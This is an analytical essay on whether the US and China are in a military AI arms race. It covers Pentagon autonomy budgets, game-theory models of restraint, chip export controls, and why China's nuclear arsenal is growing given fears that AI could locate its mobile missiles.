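Even the fourfold rise is doubtful, because the Pentagon could take up to five years to spend the money. Over five years, it would spend about $10.7 billion a year, less than it sought for 2026 alone. If it spent everything in two years, which it says it could, the yearly amount would be double the 2026 request. Much of the money also isn't for AI. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) lists $14.4 billion for defending against drones, $13.5 billion for moving supplies while under attack and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The Pentagon separately wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

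The Pentagon may not get most of this money. It asked Congress to provide it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. By mid-October 2026 Congress had not approved the money, and the House of Representatives had proposed only $60 billion of the $350 billion requested for defence through reconciliation (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026)). The Senate's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences. The Democrats' victory in November will make the full request harder to pass once the new Congress sits in January.

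Total American military spending might pass Wallace's test. The administration wants about $1.45 trillion for 2027, against roughly $1 trillion the year before, a rise of about 45 percent with the reconciliation money and about 10 percent without it, before adjusting for inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that its own version, though a record in real terms, comes to only 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average. That share is relevant to what the country can afford, but Wallace's test concerns growth. Much of the increase would pay for munitions, missile defence and ships, which is a stronger reason to hesitate before calling this an AI arms race.

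The test can't be completed for China, because its real defence spending is probably higher than announced and it publishes no figures for military AI spending. Its announced defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold.

The documents also differ on whether the American spending is aimed at China. Replicator, a drone programme that the autonomous warfare group has absorbed, began in 2023 as an explicit answer to China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the new command's approved mission, which names no rival. The Senate committee lists China alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea. The PLA's procurement requests target American warships and satellites, and its writers study American campaigns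 closely, so each side is paying attention to the other. This does not establish that an increase in one budget caused an increase in the other.

Scharre's conclusion about AI as a whole still looks right, but a small American budget is no longer evidence for it, because the United States has proposed increasing its spending on autonomous weapons at roughly the pace of an arms race. Nobody outside China can tell whether China is doing the same.

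A race could also take place without any unusual growth in spending. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the extra money did not arrive, the department would consider how many expensive weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Wallace's measure would not detect a competition in which both militaries replaced old weapons with new ones but kept their total spending the same.

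### Do arms races lead to war?

The label "arms race" matters partly because Wallace found that disputes preceded by an arms race ended in war much more often than other disputes. He studied 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Other researchers soon showed that this result depended heavily on how Wallace counted cases. He treated each pair of countries in the two world wars as a separate case, so a few very large wars supplied most of his results. When Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and most of the wars in his data did not follow one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments that expect to fight buy weapons. The build-up and the war may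 both result from an earlier quarrel, which in the US-China case would be mainly about Taiwan.

This research gives some reason to worry about a rapid build-up on both sides during a serious dispute, but it doesn't show that buying more drones makes war with China likely. AI might add a separate danger, because outsiders cannot measure the quality of a program the way they can count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that two governments could go to war because each believed its own software gave it a good chance of winning. This has not happened yet, but governments have misjudged each other's strength before many wars.

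### What else drives the pace

Commercial progress probably has the most influence on the pace of military AI software. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that profit drives innovation in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. Hegseth's rule that new models must reach the forces within 30 days of release ties the military to those companies' schedule, whatever the PLA is doing. The companies would keep competing for customers even if relations with China improved.

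The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East explain much of the demand for drones. Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in future warfare at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that Iran had used "$100,000 drones" to destroy radars worth millions. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael has said that these wars routinely involve thousands of cheap systems. Even an army unconcerned about China would want drones, and a way to shoot them down, after watching these wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that smaller wars speed up military AI competition by testing new capabilities and spreading them. They stress that they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn, so the PLA can benefit from wars it does not fight.

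Bureaucratic interest is harder to measure because nobody gives it as a reason. Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and it is supposed to start work by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer, with unusual powers to buy its own equipment. Vincent reported that its planners want to choose a commander by 7 January and told colleagues that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Once the command exists, its officers' careers will depend on autonomous weapons, and they will ask for more of them. The army, navy and air force have similar reasons to protect their older programmes, which may be why Hegseth wanted a separate command.

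Alongside these causes, the rivalry helps explain what the Pentagon wants and in what quantity. Ukrainian soldiers need cheap drones that fly a few miles, but American forces in a war over Taiwan would need aircraft and boats that can cross long stretches of ocean. The $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack also makes most sense in the Pacific. A country worried only about Iran and drug traffickers would hardly need the millions of attack drones that Hegseth says the Pentagon will eventually have.

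### Does fear of a faster enemy change the weapons?

Scharre thought the competition was dangerous even though he rejected the name "arms race". If one side let its machines choose targets and fire without waiting for a person, the other side would lose engagements because its officers took too long to approve each shot, so it would automate too. Both would end up about as strong as before, but their commanders would have less control. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, raised this problem in 2016 when he asked how American forces should respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

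Financial trading offers a precedent. Firms automated their trades to beat each other by milliseconds, which led to sudden crashes that no trader intended. Regulators responded with automatic pauses that stop trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can impose a pause on the US and Chinese armed forces, so the two governments would have to agree on one themselves.

A desire for speed can also affect weapons during development. When the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was being developed, managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous condition in which the rotors lose lift. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed after entering that condition, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign enemy, so an arms race is only one of the pressures that lead people to skip tests. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent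 haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from an idea to its first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

Several recent American decisions fit Scharre's worry. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" and created a board that can waive requirements. Military Times reported that in October he asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away" so that the department could adopt new technology faster. In May 2025 he had ordered staff cuts of about half at the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

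None of this proves that fear of China was the cause. Hegseth justified the staff cuts mainly as a way to remove duplication and save money. The army is also giving companies more access to its test ranges, which should mean more testing of some kinds. Much of the push for autonomy comes from jamming. Soldiers in Ukraine have found that a remotely piloted drone is useless once it loses its radio link, so designers would want drones that can finish a mission alone even against a slow enemy.

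The evidence is strongest for quick fielding, which Hegseth has ordered in writing. It is weaker for less thorough testing, since no one has published a comparison of how the Pentagon tested AI systems before and after his orders. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and others have warned that the American military is largely unprepared for the risks of autonomous warfare, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul vrea 54 de miliarde de dolari pentru drone autonome*. An American commission on AI predicted in 2021 that China and Russia would test their systems less rigorously than the United States, but the PLA publishes no test records that could confirm this. A badly tested Chinese weapon might start a fight by mistake, so an American general could take the prediction as a reason to be careful, but he could equally take it as a reason to hurry.

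### Two games

Whether talks can slow any of this depends on what each government wants, as two simple games help show. Suppose the United States and China must each choose between deploying a new autonomous weapon early and holding it back until testers are satisfied. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to deploy early while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China deploys early |
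|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | US 1, China 4 |
| United States deploys early | US 4, China 1 | 2 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by deploying and 3 by waiting. If China deploys, the United States gets 2 points by deploying and 1 by waiting. Deploying is better by one point either way. Chinese leaders face the same choice, so both countries deploy and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

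In an assurance game, each side thinks an untested weapon is also dangerous to its owner. Each would rather wait than deploy if the other side also waits, but neither wants to be the only one waiting.

| Assurance game | China holds back | China deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 each | US 1, China 3 |
| United States deploys early | US 3, China 1 | 2 each |

The best choice for the United States now depends on how likely it thinks China is to wait. If that probability is *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and deploying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is better when *p* is more than one half. At 40 percent, waiting is worth 2.2 and deploying 2.4, so the United States deploys. If talks convinced American officials that the probability was 60 percent, without changing the weapons or either government's aims, waiting would be worth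 2.8 and deploying 2.6, so the United States would wait.

The same talks would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Waiting is worth 1 + 2*p* there and deploying is worth 2 + 2*p*, so deploying stays one point ahead however much the two sides trust each other. An American official who became certain that China would hold back would expect to get 4 points by deploying. To change the choice, the two governments would need a penalty that takes more than one point from a cheater on average. If the penalty were three points, inspectors would have to catch more than one cheat in three.

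Verification can also help by letting each government respond to what the other has done. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a similar game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at all intellectual work. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this effect would justify restraint only if one side's holding back increased the other's chance of holding back by more than 50 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to imagine unless each government can see the other's actions.

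Even in the assurance game, a promise of restraint is weak evidence that a government will hold back. A government that secretly planned to deploy would make the same promise, because it would get 3 if the other side held back and only 2 if it didn't. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument about a similar game in 1990. Talks help more if each side reveals something that would be hard to fake, such as how its military tests its systems and who can stop a deployment.

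The two governments' incentives to cooperate probably vary by system. Neither is likely to want a program that could start a war without orders, so an understanding such as the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024, on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, has a chance of working without inspectors. An understanding on software that finds ships faster would be harder to sustain, because each side would like to be the only one that has it. Such software would also be very hard to inspect, since a drone boat's cautious software can be replaced with a much more autonomous version within a day, with no change visible to a satellite.

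### Chip controls as a brake and a grievance

The United States has also tried to slow China down directly. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training AI. Chinese companies got around this by renting computing power in other countries, so the chips never entered China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train one of its leading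 models in 2024. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send the best chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

The chip controls could slow the development of China's largest commercial models. Chinese companies would not have rented chips in Malaysia if they could easily have bought equally good ones at home. It is much less certain that the controls will slow the PLA, because a program that recognises ships needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot, and the PLA can adapt large models that others have trained. The controls may matter more to military AI in several years, if the best military software comes to depend on the newest commercial models. They also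 give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which is trying to catch up with Nvidia, and this could weaken the controls over time.

The American government says the rule will stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes it. China's commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". Two weeks later, Colby gave his assurance that the United States was not trying to strangle China, which Chinese officials may have found hard to believe after the chip rule.

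The rule's timing has several possible explanations. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, which would make the rule partly a bargaining move. It also describes pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed American domestic politics and struggles between departments. If Chinese leaders agree, they may doubt that Trump can keep his promises, which is different from believing that he wants to hold China down.

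The controls may delay some Chinese systems, and a longer lead could give American testers more time. But if Chinese leaders take the controls as proof that the United States will use every advantage it has, they will be less likely to expect American restraint, and in the assurance game their choice depends on that expectation. History suggests that this is a real problem. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The controls might still be worth this risk if they delayed a dangerous capability by years, but no public evidence shows that they have delayed any particular PLA system.

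### The rival as a reason not to slow down

According to Rendall and colleagues, Trump rejected new limits on AI in September 2026, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow "geopolitical rivals". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to try to reach AGI first by setting up a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. OpenAI has argued that copyright rules would harm the United States in its race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

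These speakers may be sincere, but most of them had other reasons to oppose the limits. OpenAI would save money if it could train on copyrighted work without paying, regardless of competition with China. Trump has opposed many business regulations unrelated to China. In December 2025 he also said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Someone who cared only about staying ahead of China probably would not have done that.

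PLA writers make the same argument about the United States, as the PLA Daily commentary on the Iran war did. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American leaders are citing a race for superintelligence that China has not joined, though China is competing in AI more broadly and in weapons.

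Even if leaders first cited the rivalry as an excuse, their words can still affect how other states act. Chinese officials read what American leaders say, and a president who promises to win gives them reason to expect no restraint from him. Scharre warned that talk of an AI arms race could persuade other states to cut corners on safety, and he advised governments to avoid it.

### What better talks could change

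Military AI did not slow when the two sides began talking again, which suggests that failed dialogue isn't driving the competition. The timing of some earlier moves does fit that explanation, since the first big chip controls came two months after China suspended military talks in August 2022 and the Pentagon announced Replicator during the same freeze. But Hegseth's "speed wins" strategy, the $53.6 billion request and the latest chip rule all came as talks revived in 2025 and 2026. The latest rule took effect while officers from both sides were holding maritime safety talks in Shanghai.

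This is a weak test, because those talks dealt with collisions and crisis calls and hardly touched on AI. Still, better telephone links probably wouldn't have much effect on the pace of military AI. The two governments disagree about Taiwan and American forces in the western Pacific, and each would want better weapons even if it understood the other's position perfectly. Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said summits would not change the basic American choice to compete.

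Poor communication probably does more harm to the character of military AI. A general who knows nothing about how the other side tests its weapons, or how much it lets them do alone, has to plan for the worst. He may then approve a system he doesn't fully trust, because he expects to face a faster one. Talks could correct that mistake where neither side wants the riskier system. Scharre suggested that governments tell each other about their testing and spend money on it, since spending is more convincing than a statement. American officers would have some trouble convincing the PLA now that the US takes testing seriously, because the defense secretary has just halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office.

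## Why is China's nuclear force growing, and what does AI have to do with it?

China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019. Its leaders seem to have settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, before the current surge in AI, so AI probably did not start the build-up. But AI may help sustain it, because Chinese military researchers now worry that American software could find the missiles that China hides so that some would survive an attack.

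### How many warheads?

China does not publish the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier. Their estimate appears in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| January 2026 | On missiles or at bases with operational forces | In storage | Usable total |
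|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |

The American stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and the Russian stockpile is about seven times the size. The gap in warheads ready for use is far wider.

These estimates come from fewer people than the number of citations suggests. Kristensen and Korda also help to produce the Federation of American Scientists' figures, which newspapers often quote as if they were independent. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in July, is from the same group and estimates about 600 warheads. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon, which has its own intelligence, put the stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024. The similarity of the two figures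 is some reassurance, although the independent researchers also draw on the Pentagon's reports.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year. SIPRI estimates that it added 20 in 2025, and at that rate it would have 720 at the end of 2030.

By the Pentagon's count, China has built more than 76 warheads a year before. Its stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, or about 100 a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that production had since slowed, and El Cronista notes that the Pentagon did not explain why. Other estimates show a steadier rise. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard University, starts from 290 warheads in 2019, which would mean an average increase of about 47 a year since then (Zhang, 2026, in *China's Nuclear Buildup*).

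The record of US forecasts gives no reason to assume that the Pentagon's present forecast of China's nuclear growth is too low, though some American analysts think it is. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging this growth, and quotes a former head of US Strategic Command who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". But older forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number it still has not reached. China could reach 1,000, but only if it builds warheads nearly four times as fast as it did in 2025.

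### Silos and submarines

Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields, which The Washington Times (2025) names as Yulin, Yumen and Hami. The missiles burn solid fuel, so crews can fire them without fuelling them first. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and Korda found no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads, though some may during drills. Defence Industry Europe, summarising SIPRI's work, reports that China is finishing another 30 silos in mountains further east.

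China's three desert silo fields are easy to find, but the large number of silos can still protect the missiles. Independent analysts found the fields in commercial satellite pictures in 2021, while they were still under construction. An attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of destroying a silo would probably aim two warheads at it, so attacking all 320 would take 640 warheads. That is nearly half of the about 1,370 warheads the United States has on its ballistic missiles. If American planners could not tell which silos were full, they would have to attack all 320 to destroy a little over 100 missiles.

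The number of warheads on each missile affects this calculation. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because two incoming warheads could destroy all ten, whereas attacking a missile with one warhead uses two to destroy one. China has been able to put several warheads on a missile since the 1980s and has done so on some types, but Kristensen and Korda do not think it has done so in the new silos. The 320 silos would need 320 warheads at one per missile and 960 at three, which is one reason forecasts of the arsenal vary so much.

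China also has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The Pentagon believes at least one is at sea nearly all the time, and US officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that it may have nuclear warheads aboard. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, flown to its maximum range for the first time. From waters near China, a JL-2 could reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii but not the continental United States.

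This is a little puzzling, because the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. China may have wanted to show that its submarines could fire the missiles they carry, or to use up an old missile. Perry World House counts the test as only China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024.

The submarines are probably the weakest part of the force. China has few of them, the next class is late, and the US Navy has spent decades tracking Soviet and Russian submarines, which were often quieter than China's. China bases its missile submarines on Hainan, the island where the damaged American surveillance aircraft landed in 2001. Some of the flights and survey voyages that the PLA tries to discourage presumably help the US Navy track these submarines.

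### Firing before the attack lands

Early-warning counterstrike means launching missiles from their silos before an incoming attack can destroy them. To do this, China would need several systems to work in sequence. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the enemy's rockets and sends an alert, and ground radars then pick up the approaching missiles. China's leaders decide whether to retaliate, and crews carry out the order.

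The Pentagon reports progress on most of these steps. China has at least three early-warning satellites and several large radars that could confirm what the satellites detect. Russia and the United States also require two independent kinds of detection before they believe a warning. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which it would need to do in a real counterstrike. In drills, some of its units stay on high alert or practise launching before incoming missiles can hit them.

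An American missile would take half an hour to arrive, so China would have about 26 minutes after the alert to confirm the attack, decide whether to retaliate and launch its missiles. A missile from a submarine close to China might take only 12 minutes, which would leave eight.

China does not yet seem able to respond this way with much of its force. It stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles, and crews could hardly fetch and fit them within 26 minutes. A full counterstrike posture would require China to keep warheads on many missiles every day and would make a false alarm far more dangerous. The Chinese government says its policy has not changed, and it repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in a November 2025 white paper.

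### Parity or survival?

Some American officials and analysts who are alarmed by the build-up think China wants to match the United States. Others think it wants to threaten its neighbours or be able to fight a limited nuclear war. There is evidence to support their concerns. By Kristensen and Korda's count, China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that China is also working on lower-yield weapons, which are better suited to a battlefield than to a city. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, asked whether China was still committed to its traditional, limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States.

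Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, thinks China is following its old strategy against a new adversary. He says its leaders have always sized the nuclear force against whichever state they feared most. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. The Soviet Union became China's main enemy in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border. In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped building. China still had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally.

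Zhang argues that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and that China's small nuclear force no longer met their own standard of a reliable ability to strike back. They decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

Earlier research supports much of this. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued that China built its force to ensure it could answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described decades of Chinese worry about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. It said Chinese leaders had long avoided a large build-up because they saw no immediate threat and had other priorities, but that this changed as disputes with Western countries grew. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, concluded that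 China was responding partly to American defences and nuclear doctrine, and was not seeking numerical superiority.

The pace of the buildup also supports Zhang's explanation. Even at 76 warheads a year, China would need about 40 years to reach today's American stockpile. But the lower-yield weapons fit his explanation badly, since a country that only wants to retaliate against cities has little use for them. His sources are also limited, because Chinese authors write under Party censorship and would be unlikely to describe a decision by Xi as aggressive.

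The two readings overlap, because a force that could survive an American attack would also protect China if it attacked Taiwan. The United States could no longer hope to disarm China before the fighting spread. American commanders therefore have reason to worry about the new missiles even if they accept Zhang's history. Still, the evidence so far suggests that China's wish for a force that can survive an attack explains the force's size better than a drive for parity does. Zhang's explanation would become much harder to defend if China kept building quickly after it was confident it could retaliate, or if it put several warheads on every silo missile.

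### Treaty limits, missile defence and testing

Zhang expects the future size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on what the United States builds. Two American policies have become more threatening to China since 2025.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required the two to exchange data about their forces. China was never a party, but the treaty also limited how many American warheads could be aimed at China. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 400 warheads in storage for its land-based missiles and about 925 for its submarines. Loading all of them would add about 1,325 deployed warheads, more than twice China's stockpile. Doing so would take time, and Donald Trump had not done it in his first year back in office. Some American advocates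 of larger forces want him to, and cite China's build-up as the reason.

Trump has said he would like the United States, Russia and China to reduce their nuclear arsenals. China has shown little interest, and Russia wants Britain and France included. China would see an equal limit of about 1,500 deployed warheads as permission to build more, and a freeze at current numbers as locking in its inferiority.

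The other change is Golden Dome, a much larger system of air and missile defences that Trump ordered in January 2025. The United States already had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which officials had justified mainly by the threat from North Korea. His order also covered attacks by major powers and called for interceptors in space.

Missile defence worries a country with a small arsenal more than one with a large one. Suppose Golden Dome could stop 30 warheads. That would hardly matter if China fired 600, but if an American first strike had left China with only 35, just five would get through. Chinese planners therefore have to consider missile defence together with the American weapons that would strike first. Nobody knows how well Golden Dome will work, but China has to order missiles years before it can find out.

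The United States and China are also in dispute over nuclear testing. The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in 1992 and China in 1996. Both have signed the treaty banning such tests, but neither has ratified it. In October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions. In December 2025 China's embassy in Washington said that China was keeping to its testing moratorium, according to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it, and the international body that monitors the ban said its network had not detected an event consistent with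 a nuclear test. The network can miss very small explosions, so this doesn't fully settle the question.

Zhang writes that the build-up uses warhead designs China completed before it stopped testing. If so, China can make hundreds more warheads without new tests. If either China or the United States resumed testing, it would matter more for new types of weapon, including lower-yield ones, than for the current build-up, and it would give the other country an excuse to do the same.

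### How AI could help to find a missile

China protects many of its missiles by putting them on trucks and moving them between garages, tunnels and launch sites. According to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, the Pentagon estimates that China has thousands of underground military facilities. To destroy a launcher on a truck, an attacker has to know where it will be when the warhead arrives.

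No single sensor is good enough to track a moving truck. Optical satellites take sharp pictures but cannot see through cloud. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but their images are harder to read. Receivers in orbit or on aircraft can pick up a unit's radio signals, unless the unit stays silent. Each satellite also sees an area only briefly as it passes over. People could combine the data by hand, but they would be too slow to keep up with the truck.

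The kind of software that both militaries want for finding ships could also find mobile missile launchers faster, by checking whether a radio came on near a vehicle of the right length and directing the next satellite to photograph it again. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) describes how machine learning could alert commanders to launcher movements by combining drones with large collections of intelligence. If each source independently had a 20 percent chance of spotting a launcher on a given day, three sources would together have about a 49 percent chance. Ten would have about an 89 percent chance, unless the launcher stayed in a tunnel, where none of them could detect it.

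AI could help sensors detect submarines by picking out the faint sound of an engine from the noise of waves, fish and merchant ships. It could also coordinate many cheap underwater drones. Submarines would still be hard to find because sound behaves unpredictably in water and the ocean is large. But China has only six missile submarines, each with 12 missiles, so an attacker who found one could destroy a sixth of China's sea-based nuclear force.

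A simple formula shows why Chinese planners would care about a better search. If China has *N* launchers, the expected number left after an attack is:

survivors = *N* × (1 − chance found × chance destroyed if found)

| Launchers | Chance found | Chance destroyed if found | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 15 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 110 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 |

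Doubling the number of launchers doubles the number that survive. Better searching can more than offset that gain, because raising the chance of finding each launcher from 50 to 95 percent cuts the number of survivors by almost three-quarters. China would then need about 380 launchers to have 55 survivors again.

The chance of destroying a mobile launcher depends on the speed of the attack as well as its accuracy. If American leaders took 15 minutes to decide on an attack and the missile took 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the decision took 90 seconds, the area would shrink to about 1,400 square kilometres. A warhead that destroyed everything within four kilometres would cover only about 50 square kilometres, so the attacker would still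 need at least 28 warheads for one launcher. To use fewer, the attacker would have to track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or attack from much closer.

### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military and civilian researchers worry mainly that AI would let US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, also interviewed experts and former American officials for the report, published on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the review.

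Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science in Beijing estimated that AI and other technologies could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* stresses that this was a scenario, so the researchers were not claiming that the United States can already do it. A president probably could not weigh a nuclear attack properly in 90 seconds, whatever the software did. The estimate is unrelated to the 90 seconds in which Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch.

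Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China feared an American strike as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*. If Chinese commanders believe this, the usual advice to spread out mobile missiles in a crisis becomes risky, because moving them would expose them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that China had to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence in an extreme case. The same combination makes Golden Dome worrying to a small nuclear power.

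Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, said that the American lead in advanced chips added to the worry. If he is right, the export controls meant to keep China behind in AI may also give it a reason to want more warheads. The PLA's Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear weapons, is also studying how AI could help its ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences.

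The review is good evidence that the fear is widespread among Chinese specialists, but weaker evidence about Xi and the few people who decide how many missiles to build. La Nouvelle Tribune noted that the investigation included no official statement from Beijing and did not show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles. Military researchers in any country also have a reason to describe threats that would justify a bigger budget. AI can't explain the silos, because Xi's government had begun building them by 2020, and the worries about American missile defence and precise weapons are much older.

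There is little public evidence that the United States uses AI for this purpose in its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, but assume it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. That is only partly reassuring to China, because the software that searches satellite images for missiles may belong to an intelligence agency and have no formal connection to nuclear weapons.

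### Could the United States destroy them all?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear forces around the world were becoming much easier to destroy. States had traditionally protected their missiles by hardening silos with concrete and hiding launchers and submarines. Lieber and Press thought that accurate missiles had largely overcome hardening, and that better sensors were now overcoming concealment. Sensors were collecting more kinds of signals from more places, watching for longer, producing sharper images and sending data faster. AI strengthens this argument because it can help militaries interpret the data in time to use it.

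Their detailed example was hunting mobile missiles in North Korea, which is small and has few good roads. China is about 80 times as large. Its air defences would make it very dangerous for drones to circle over the interior, and its missile units have many more places to hide.

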